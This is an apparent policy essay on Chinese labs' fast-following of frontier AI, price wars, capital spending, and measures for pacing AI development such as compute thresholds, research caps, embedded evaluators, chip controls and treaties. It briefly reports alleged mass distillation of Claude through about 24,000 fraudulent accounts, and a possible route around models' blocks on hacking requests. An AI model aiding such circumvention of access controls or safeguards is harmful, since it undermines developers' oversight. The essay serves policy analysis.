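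Moonshot has also kept K3's chip type, chip-hours and amount of training text to itself, as Tencent Technology (2026), in *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, points out. But K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses 104.2 billion of them for each fragment of text. If it trained on as much text as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the rule of thumb gives:

6 × 104.2 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about twice V4-Pro's compute and six times V3's. At V3's training speed and $2 per chip-hour, pre-training would have taken 17 million chip-hours and cost about $34 million. The cost would have been $17 million with half as much text and $67 million with twice as much. These figures exclude reinforcement learning, which was probably substantial, since Moonshot created 51.2 million isolated test environments while training and evaluating K3.

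Denain and Wu found that three other companies spent 10% to 23% of their research compute on final runs. If Moonshot's share was in that range, a $34 million run would imply $150 million to $350 million of research compute. That is far more than the $5.6 million people associate with DeepSeek, but far less than the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

K3 is weaker evidence about what developers can do without the best American chips. Tencent Technology guessed that Moonshot had thousands of chips equivalent to Nvidia's older Hopper generation and no large systems of the newest kind. But the US government says Moonshot bought systems with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and rented more computing abroad (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). Meituan, a food-delivery company that says it trained on Chinese chips alone,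 is a better test. Gordon reports that its LongCat-2.0 model matched what OpenAI and Anthropic had released in February. So by July, a company without American chips could be about five months behind the frontier, though Meituan is a large company and not a cheap startup.

### Accusations of copying

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation of distillation in February 2026. It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to score answers against a marking guide, which would make Claude a grader for reinforcement learning. Earlier that month, OpenAI had told a congressional committee that people linked to DeepSeek were bypassing its access restrictions by sending requests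 through intermediaries. OpenAI's accusation is harder to assess because it focused more on methods than volumes.

The three companies that Anthropic named did not immediately respond to reporters. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in its peer-reviewed paper on R1. It said it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web text it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model might have learned from them indirectly. Moonshot says in its technical report that it trained K3 by combining nine teacher models, all built in-house, but those teachers could have learned from Claude.

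The amount of text allegedly copied is tiny compared with all the text a model trains on. Even if each exchange held 10,000 tokens, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would come to 34 billion tokens, about 0.1% of what V4-Pro trained on. But a small amount of the right text can teach a skill. DeepSeek turned several small models from other companies into good reasoning models by training them on about 800,000 examples that R1 had helped produce. Moonshot allegedly collected more than four times that many exchanges, and DeepSeek less than a fifth as many. On these numbers, copying from Claude could have helped Moonshot and MiniMax a good deal, but it can hardly explain DeepSeek's models. However, Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and outsiders can't check its logs.

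Independent observers have offered only judgements of how much K3 copied. Mowshowitz calls it "somewhat distilled", and Bakker thought distillation alone could not explain it. The timing supports Bakker, because Anthropic's Fable 5, the model people compared K3 with, came out only about five weeks before it. Pre-training a model of K3's size and then teaching it to act as an agent takes much longer than that, so Moonshot must have done most of the work before it could copy anything from Fable 5, though it could have copied earlier Claude models.

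The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 was much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. American companies block many hacking requests to their public models, so a developer that relied on copying would have fewer examples to learn from. K3.1 Pro's large gains in hacking count against this explanation, unless Moonshot found a way around the blocks. Programs can check whether an attack worked, so Moonshot could have trained the skill with its own reinforcement learning. But the gains were measured on different tests, and K3.1 Pro might still do badly on the Chrome test.

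### Methods that others take from Chinese labs

Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum in 2026 that scarce compute had "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency" (Fortune, 2026). The design of K3 supports her account. An ordinary language model has layers that compare each fragment of text with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. K3 replaces three-quarters of these layers with Kimi Delta Attention, which updates a memory of fixed size as it reads, so doubling the text only doubles the work in the replaced layers.

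Another of K3's methods, Attention Residuals, lets later layers draw directly on the results of much earlier ones. Usually each layer receives only a running total in which early results get diluted. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that this change makes compute 1.25 times as effective. At an Nvidia conference in March, four months before K3's release, Yang described work on the model's design and training, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026).

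Other developers use Chinese methods too. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, K3 saves memory with a technique that DeepSeek introduced in V2 and improves on the way V3 spread work among its experts. Z.ai uses DeepSeek's faster way of searching earlier text. *Complex KDA* (2026) extends Kimi Delta Attention, and *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it as a test case. American companies have also borrowed from Chinese developers. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines used an earlier Kimi model to generate early training data for its Inkling model, and that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its own model.

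So Chinese labs share a stock of published methods that they would still have if American labs slowed down. But few of these methods are purely Chinese. Kimi Delta Attention builds on earlier published designs, including DeltaNet. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a training method based on Muon, which came from the public contest to train small models quickly. Moonshot's claimed 2.5-fold gain between K2 and K3, about a year apart, is close to the usual estimates for the whole field, so it does not show that Moonshot improves faster than others.

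Chinese labs have been less original in deciding what to build. In Cloutier and colleagues' history, a frontier lab starts each era with a new kind of model, and others then work out how the lab built it. Interconnects similarly says that the best closed models keep making new tasks possible and leave open models in "perpetual catch-up". A lab that can make reasoning models cheaply might not have thought of making them.

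### If the leaders slowed down

How a slowdown would affect followers depends on how fast they could advance with nobody ahead of them. A simple formula separates this from the help they get by following:

follower's speed = own speed + pull × lag

Speeds are fractions of the leaders' present speed, and the lag is in months of progress at that speed. The pull is how much each month of lag helps the follower, whether through distillation, published papers or knowing that something is possible. If the lag holds steady at four months, the follower's speed must be 1. But its own speed could be 0.2 with a pull of 0.2, or 0.8 with a pull of 0.05. A steady lag looks the same in both cases, but a slowdown would have very different results:

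| Follower's own speed | Leaders slow to three-quarters speed | Leaders slow to half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Lag settles at 2.8 months | Lag settles at 1.5 months |
| 0.5 | Lag settles at 2 months | Lag shrinks towards zero |
| 0.8 | Follower takes the lead after 32 months | Follower takes the lead after 10 months |

In the first row, the followers depend heavily on the leaders and soon slow to the leaders' speed, as supporters of the dependence argument expect. In the last row, they overtake the leaders, which fits the catch-up argument. Even then, the frontier would advance at only 80% of its old speed with the followers in front, unless leading brought them more money and chips.

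Ending distillation would not settle which row is right, because the change in the lag would not reveal the followers' own speed. If the lag doubled from about 4.5 months to nine, in line with the estimate by DeepSeek's researchers, the pull in the formula would have halved. Distillation would then account for about as much of the pull as everything else followers learn from the leaders.

The work on K3's design suggests Moonshot's own speed is well above 0.2, at least in making models more efficient. The history of who started each era suggests it is below 1, because followers would have to find new directions as well as cheaper methods. Followers that use strong AI models in their research may become less dependent on the frontier over time. The middle row seems a reasonable guess, but the evidence is too thin to rule out the other two.

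Even if the leaders slowed down, they might not quickly find out whether a follower could lead. After six months at half speed, the lag would be 2.3 months in the first row, 1.9 in the second and 1.4 in the third. Today's measurements of a single model can differ by six months, so the leaders could not reliably tell these cases apart. A better sign would be a follower developing a new kind of capability that no leader had shown to be possible.

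## What cheaper models do to prices, profits and spending

Kimi K3 came out a few months behind the best American models. A million tokens of its output cost $15, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Gordon. (A token is a fragment of text, averaging about three-quarters of a word.) Such competition could slow frontier development or speed it up. If the leaders have to cut prices to keep their customers, they may have less profit to spend on research, which is why some people think a pacing policy is unnecessary. But lower prices could attract so much new use that the leaders earn more than before, and having rivals close behind would give them a reason to release their next models sooner.

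The growth in use is called the Jevons effect, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient.

### What an 80% price cut does to revenue

Suppose a developer sells $1 billion worth of tokens a month. It spends $400 million of that on the computing needed to serve its customers and has $600 million left for research and everything else. Then it cuts its price by 80%:

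new revenue = old revenue × 0.2 × growth in use

If the price falls by 80%, use has to rise fivefold to keep the developer's revenue the same. Revenue falls to 60% of its old level if use triples, and rises to 160% if use rises eightfold.

Revenue is not what pays for research, though. The money left over also depends on whether serving each token has become cheaper:

| Use rises | New revenue | Left over if each token costs 80% less to serve | Left over if each token costs 60% less to serve |
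|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $600 million | $360 million | $120 million |
| 5-fold | $1 billion | $600 million | $200 million |
| 8-fold | $1.6 billion | $960 million | $320 million |

In the bottom right-hand case, revenue grows by 60%, but the money left for research falls by almost half because the developer's cost of serving customers more than triples, from $400 million to $1.28 billion. A price war could therefore enrich the companies that supply computing while leaving frontier developers with less money for research.

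Economists describe the response of buyers with a number called the price elasticity of demand:

growth in use = (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity

At an elasticity of 1, a price change leaves revenue unchanged. The threefold rise in use corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.7, and the eightfold rise to about 1.3.

### January 2025

Investors first bet that cheap models would reduce spending on chips. On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value, a record for one day. American AI infrastructure companies together lost nearly $1 trillion.

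The journalist Lovely described the aftermath in the *Obsolete* newsletter that February. Nvidia's shares were soon down only 1% for the month. Rental prices for its H100 chips had risen sharply after V3 came out in December, according to SemiAnalysis, and did not ease after R1. In the week of the crash, the Japanese firm SoftBank was reportedly seeking to invest up to $25 billion in OpenAI at a valuation near $300 billion, almost double that of a few months earlier. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that the Jevons paradox had struck again.

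Chip rental prices are better evidence than Nadella's remark, because Microsoft has an interest in selling computing, and better than share prices, because people rent chips to use them. But rental prices could have risen for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek.

Lovely was less optimistic about companies that only build models. If Amodei was right that V3's cost fit the existing trend, American companies had already made similar savings and had been keeping them as profit. Matching DeepSeek's prices would then cut their revenue per token without making tokens cheaper to serve. OpenAI quickly released a small version of o3, its next reasoning model, at roughly double DeepSeek's price, which suggests competition affected its prices and timing.

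### How buyers respond to lower prices

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, made one of the more careful estimates of elasticity. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same model there at prices that vary from day to day, so the researchers could see how many tokens each host sold as its price changed. They estimated an elasticity just above 1. At an elasticity of 1.1, an 80% price cut would increase use 5.9-fold and revenue by 17%.

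That figure is for one host's sales of one model. A host that cuts its price takes some customers from other hosts, which adds nothing to total use. The whole market's response should therefore be smaller, and Demirer and colleagues see limited scope for a Jevons effect in the short run. The response could be larger over several years, because companies need time to build products that rely on cheap tokens. The researchers also could not fully separate the effect of price from other influences on demand.

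*State of AI* (2026) makes a cruder comparison and finds that a model priced 10% lower gets only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Expensive models are usually better, which hides much of the effect of price, so cutting a given model's price could raise its use by more than this. The comparison still suggests that many buyers will pay extra for quality. Two of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models cost about $2 per million tokens on average and got about as much use as good models that cost less than $0.40.

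Buyers also use much of their savings to buy better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, yet the average price customers paid per token had stayed roughly constant. Customers also switched to new models quickly, as the ten leading models in the data had only a fifth of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. This gives developers a strong reason to release their next models soon.

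Developers also benefit from being first. *State of AI* found that some groups of customers who adopted a model when it first made a new kind of work practical were unusually loyal. About 40% of those who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it in the fifth month, a far higher share than among later adopters. If cheap followers can soon match what a leader already sells, the leader has even more reason to reach the next such capability first.

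Alvin Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that models are rapidly becoming a commodity, with Chinese ones selling at about a tenth of American prices. The evidence from 2025 counts against the commodity claim. Open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones with similar test scores, but they never accounted for more than 30% of the tokens in Demirer and colleagues' data.

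By the summer of 2026 the market had moved in Graylin's direction. Gordon reports that Chinese models supplied 57% of the tokens that American firms used on OpenRouter in one week of July. But Liu (2026) reports in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 kinds of task. The leading American developers were losing volume much faster than revenue. OpenRouter's data probably overstate even the loss of volume, because its customers can switch models easily and many large companies buy directly from developers.

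As AI has become cheaper, some companies have spent less on it and others have spent more. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving more of its staff to Chinese models. At Vercel, which provides tools for web developers, the average price of a token fell 13.6% in July while use rose 59% and spending rose 37%, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Vercel's customers were probably finding new uses for AI anyway. If the lower price had caused all of the extra use, the elasticity would be about 3.2, far above the estimate from OpenRouter.

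### The price cuts of 2026

The price of using AI models was falling long before Kimi K3. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, and that competition replaced technology as the main cause around May 2024. It also estimates that a model that cost a tenth as much to train costs about 63% less to use.

On 30 July 2026, two weeks after K3 came out, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest current model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% and the price of its mid-range model, Terra, by 20%. It did not change the price of its best model, Sol. The models were only three weeks old, whereas price cuts often come months after a launch (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). That summer, Anthropic also dropped a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5. Liu attributes both companies' decisions to Chinese competition.

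OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits efficiency instead. Sol had rewritten some of the software that runs the company's models, which helped cut the cost of serving Sol by 20%, and had designed experiments that made generating tokens more than 15% more efficient. Even if these gains are separate, together they would lower costs by only about 30%. Similar gains for the smaller models could explain Terra's price cut, but not Luna's. The rest of Luna's cut must have come from other improvements, a lower profit margin or a launch price that was too high. Competition probably mattered, since OpenAI cut prices most where cheap rivals were strongest and not at all at the top of its range.

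Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna in September at half their predecessors' prices or less. The price of Luna's output had fallen from about $6 to $0.50 per million tokens in 11 weeks.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | Gordon, July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | Gordon, July 2026 |
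| GPT-5.6 Terra | About $15, then $12 | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $10 | Liu, August 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $10 | Franzen, September 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | Liu, August 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | About $6, then $1.20 | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.87 | Gordon, July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | Franzen, September 2026 |

These models differ in ability, and some use more tokens than others for the same task. Still, the table shows that a leading American developer can charge less per token than DeepSeek does.

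Mills (2026) reported in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, published by Axios in September, that use was rising dramatically as prices fell. The trading firm Citadel Securities had found that total spending on AI was rising too. Morgan Stanley, which is one of the banks handling Anthropic's stock offering, expected Chinese competition to increase demand for computing by bringing in customers who could not afford AI before. However, Mills notes that the price war was squeezing margins. When xAI released a model that competed on price, new models from rivals wiped out much of its advantage within 24 hours.

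### Capital spending since DeepSeek

The four largest American spenders on data centres are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta. Their capital spending has almost tripled in two years:

| Year | Combined capital spending | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $250 billion | |
| 2025 | About $410 billion | +64% |
| 2026 (planned) | $720–740 billion | +76% to +80% |

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the plans for 2026, and its figures also imply the 2024 total. The technology site Tom's Hardware gives the 2025 total. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the 2026 plans come to as much as $828 billion with Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI.

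This refutes the January 2025 prediction that cheap training would soon make spending collapse, but it does not show that cheap training caused the increase. Cheap rivals have held spending back if the four companies would have planned $900 billion for 2026 without DeepSeek and its successors, and pushed it up if they would have planned $600 billion. Nobody can observe what they would have planned, and they had other reasons to spend more. AI agents became much more useful, and the American companies were racing one another as well as China.

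The months around K3's release don't settle the matter either. Between January and July 2026 the four companies raised their combined spending plans from about $640 billion to $720–745 billion. By October the total had hardly changed. Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion, because outside suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity. Companies order chips and buildings long in advance, so three months is too short for lost profits to have much effect on spending.

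Capital spending is also an imperfect measure of how fast frontier AI is advancing. Much of the money pays for computing that customers rent, and those customers may use it to run open-weight models. Demand for cheap AI could therefore fill new data centres without funding any frontier training runs.

Anthropic's accounts are more direct evidence, because the company depends on selling access to its models. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year before. It earned 67 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in late 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Its profit margins were therefore improving while Chinese models got cheaper and better.

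Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, when K3 came out. Revenue grew 45% to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling in the second quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) mostly blames disappointing models and strong competition from OpenAI. A price war could also slow growth, but the adjusted operating margin was still 11%, about the same as in the first half of the year.

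Anthropic's profits could still shrink quickly. In the second quarter it had revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion. If it had had to halve its prices and usage had not increased, its revenue would have been $5.8 billion, leaving only $200 million for salaries and other costs.

### Signs of strain

The largest companies are running short of spare cash. In the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow, the money a company's operations bring in less its capital spending, was minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta (王, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*). Microsoft's was plus $18.6 billion, partly because of the late deliveries. The credit-rating firm S&P expects negative cash flow at six large companies in both 2026 and 2027, and a recovery by 2029.

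Cheap models are probably not the main cause. Cloud revenue grew 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google over the year. The companies are short of cash because their spending has grown even faster than that. (Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion EU fine.)

Investors have begun to worry about AI spending. On 30 October, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of this worry and partly because the chipmaker Intel gave a poor forecast. A week earlier, Meta's shares had fallen 7% after it reported results that beat expectations. Meta still has more than $82 billion in cash and securities, but Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, writes that the boom now depends on markets continuing to fund it. If they stopped, frontier development might slow without any agreement, but the timing would depend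 on investors rather than on when safety researchers needed more time.

### How willing companies are to slow down

Anthropic has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing, and it must pay 70% of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz puts its total commitments at roughly $800 billion. At the third quarter's rate, $441 billion is more than six years of revenue. Anthropic could slow its research and use the chips to serve customers, but cheap rivals make it less certain that customers would keep buying from a company that releases new models less often than its competitors.

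Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own but regards the rest of pacing as useless unless the whole industry takes part. Its postponed training run and 14-day wait are small exceptions. Mowshowitz also finds that recursive self-improvement is central to Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. That is in tension with Amodei's wish for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

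The law leaves Anthropic some room to give up profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But this duty does not set how much profit the company should give up.

A shortage of cash gives some of the leading AI companies another reason to want a joint slowdown, though a weaker one if low-cost followers stay out of it. Cloud companies have less to fear from slower progress in models, since they can make money by running anyone's. If cheap tokens keep attracting new use, their data centres could stay full even while frontier research slows. They would lose more from a limit on total computing than from one on research alone. Meta has no large cloud business and earns its return on AI mainly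 through better advertising. It is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control. Investors would therefore have trouble forcing Zuckerberg, who opposes a coordinated slowdown, to spend less.

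## Whether a slower pace can be enforced when training is cheap

Companies that owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computing may not slow down for long unless someone makes them. Governments could limit training compute, cap research, put evaluators inside companies or control chips. How well these measures work depends on whom they target. Pacing a few leading developers means supervising well-known companies with enormous data centres. Stopping a determined state means finding work that its government wants to hide. Stopping small groups means keeping a capability from everyone who can afford to train a model that has it, and their number grows every year as costs fall.

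### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce its risks and report serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and so does a draft federal law (Maldonado, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*). None of these laws limits the size of a training run, but a pacing law could use the same kind of threshold to decide which developers to slow down.

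DeepSeek V3's final run used about a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold. Pre-training V4-Pro took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, though later stages of training may have pushed the total over it.

As budgets grow, more models cross a fixed threshold. When the Biden administration introduced a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10²⁵.

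Meanwhile, greater efficiency lets developers train equally capable models with less compute, so some of these models drop below the line:

years until a capability drops below the threshold = ln(compute it takes today ÷ threshold) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

| Compute the capability takes today | Drops below 10²⁵ FLOP at 3× a year | Drops below 10²⁵ FLOP at 4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.0 years | 0.8 years |
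| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.2 years | 3.3 years |

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP dates from 2023. To keep catching models as good as a 10²⁵ FLOP model of that year, the EU would have had to lower the threshold 27-fold by 2026 at the slower rate, or 64-fold at the faster one. To catch only frontier models, it would have had to raise the threshold. So people who agree that the threshold is outdated can want opposite changes. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to spare local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but it had not committed to doing so by April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

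Training compute is also getting harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether it should include compute another model used to write the training text, or compute used in failed stretches of a run. They also point out that reasoning models do better when they have longer to think, which does not add to their training compute. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at programming and almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

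Defenders of compute thresholds meant them as only a rough measure of danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended them as a first filter, because a regulator can measure compute early and check it from outside the company, and proposed closer scrutiny of the models the filter catches. The filter can still pick out the leading developers' largest training runs, but it is much less useful for finding every model with a given dangerous ability.

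### Capability tests and rules for whole companies

One remedy is to regulate models by what they can do. The American think tank Third Way notes that the Commission can already designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Efficiency gains would not make such a definition outdated.

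Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings a model under regulation. Such abilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Mandatory outside testing would reduce the first problem, but testers would still need to know which models to test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate whole companies, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company's spending changes more slowly than its training methods and is easier for officials to understand. The rule would also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as careless handling of a secret training method.

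A spending rule would easily cover OpenAI, but it would probably have missed MiniMax and Z.ai, whose disclosed spending on research compute was far below $1 billion. It might also have missed DeepSeek before its spending jumped in 2026. California's strictest rules apply only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, which would leave out many of the same companies. Such rules suit a policy for pacing the leaders, but they exempt the followers that the catch-up argument is about.

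### Caps on research compute

Parrack suggests a cap on all research compute. It would cover experiments as well as final runs, so a developer couldn't escape it by using less compute for its final run.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in August 2026, sets out a detailed plan. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving no more than 5% for improving its models. Auditors with extensive access would check the shares. Because they could not easily tell safety research from other research, the company would have to publish the results of its safety work and most of the code. It would then gain little by disguising capability research as safety research, since its competitors would benefit too. However, developers behind the frontier would also get any efficient methods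 that came out of the published work.

Better algorithms weaken a compute cap gradually. Suppose a lab's compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow fourfold a year, so its effective compute, the product of the two, grows sixteenfold. If a cap freezes the lab's compute, its effective compute still grows fourfold a year, half the old pace on a logarithmic scale. To hold that growth to a doubling each year, the regulator would have to halve the cap every year.

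A cap would slow progress more than this if researchers need growing amounts of compute to find better algorithms. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) found reason to expect a smaller effect. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3 and estimated the compute used to research each. About half would have been possible with no more total compute than it took to train the 2019 model GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same calculations.

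These results are based on published successes and leave out failed experiments and much of the later work of checking that a method still helps in large models. The compute used to develop innovations was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap might slow future research more than it would have slowed past research.

Barnett also gives every innovation equal weight, though some matter far more than others. The research behind the Transformer took only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/80,000 of the compute in V3's final run, so a strict cap would not have prevented its invention. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, so developers confined to small runs could have missed most of the benefit.

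AI Futures Project also proposes that companies be allowed to automate research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. That wait is far longer than Anthropic's 14 days, or the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law. But the best open-weight models trail the released frontier by about four months, so a developer outside the rule might do its research with a better model than the leaders could use.

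### Evaluators inside companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can learn things that can't be learned from measuring its compute use. Under Amodei's plan, they would have desks, badges, company laptops and almost the same permissions as the company's own risk staff, and could publish their findings, according to Constantin. They would examine training methods as well as finished models. If the company learned to reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute, the evaluators could find out before the model was released, giving regulators time to lower their compute thresholds.

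Cheap training increases the number of companies that need evaluators, though it does not make evaluators less effective within each company. Assigning five evaluators to each company would take 30 people for six companies and 300 for 60. The companies that most need watching may also be the least likely to volunteer for evaluation.

The law can make up for some of this. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring frontier developers to engage at least one independent evaluator. The EU has had the power to demand access to frontier models since 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If 165 models pass 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, the EU's 36-person team will have between four and five models per person, though many will be old. The Commission has begun questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents,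 according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It has much less leverage over a developer that does no business in Europe.

### Chip controls and agreements between states

Chip controls limit the compute a developer can get, but efficiency gains reduce the number of chips it needs to train a given model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, with a threefold gain each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters to catch the same kind of training.

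In an older projection, the think tank CNAS expected the cost of any given capability to fall about a thousandfold in five years. It also expected developers without the newest chips to fall further behind the frontier. Chip controls can therefore help preserve a lead even if they don't stop older capabilities from spreading.

Controls on chips have some practical advantages, because only a few factories make advanced chips and most of the world's AI computing power is in a small number of large data centres. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, wants governments to preserve this concentration by tracking chips, requiring new ones to report their location, and encouraging small buyers to rent computing instead of owning it. He says the tools for checking what chips are doing are not yet robust enough to withstand a state. IFP recommends a consortium to develop better tools, with a fully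 verifiable data centre as one of its projects.

MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty that would use such tools. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would:

- ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would rule out a run like V3's;
- require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP;
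- allow groups of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, only in monitored facilities (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025).

Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition could take stronger measures to disrupt a dangerous project. The draft would halt frontier development, possibly for decades, so it goes well beyond pacing. But Barnett argues that slowing AI requires largely the same monitoring as halting it, at least if governments want to be very sure of compliance.

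Scher and colleagues think a treaty would have to reach almost every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Faster efficiency gains would shorten both periods.

The political prospects for international oversight are unpromising for now. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU supports a proposal by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety, but that the Trump administration opposes international regulation.

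### Restricting research

The most controversial part of the MIRI draft is a ban on research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or verification harder. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think limits on compute would fail without the ban. If the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls threefold a year, the largest cluster that can go unmonitored must shrink at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100 chips would fall to five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Eventually ordinary computers would be powerful enough to train a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those even if governments could.

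Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of progress at the usual rate. A jump like that could undermine a threshold before anyone had time to lower it.

The ban would exempt work on specific applications, such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research. Governments would check compliance mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

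Critics can object that a state could abuse the power to track researchers and centralise computing. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence is more likely to produce tyranny, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. Their reply will not persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off.

A ban could also stop useful safety work, which pacing is supposed to give researchers more time to do. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capabilities. A ban would be difficult to enforce too. Barnett says states that keep inspectors out of military data centres may also refuse to open secret research programmes. He adds that tracking people would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

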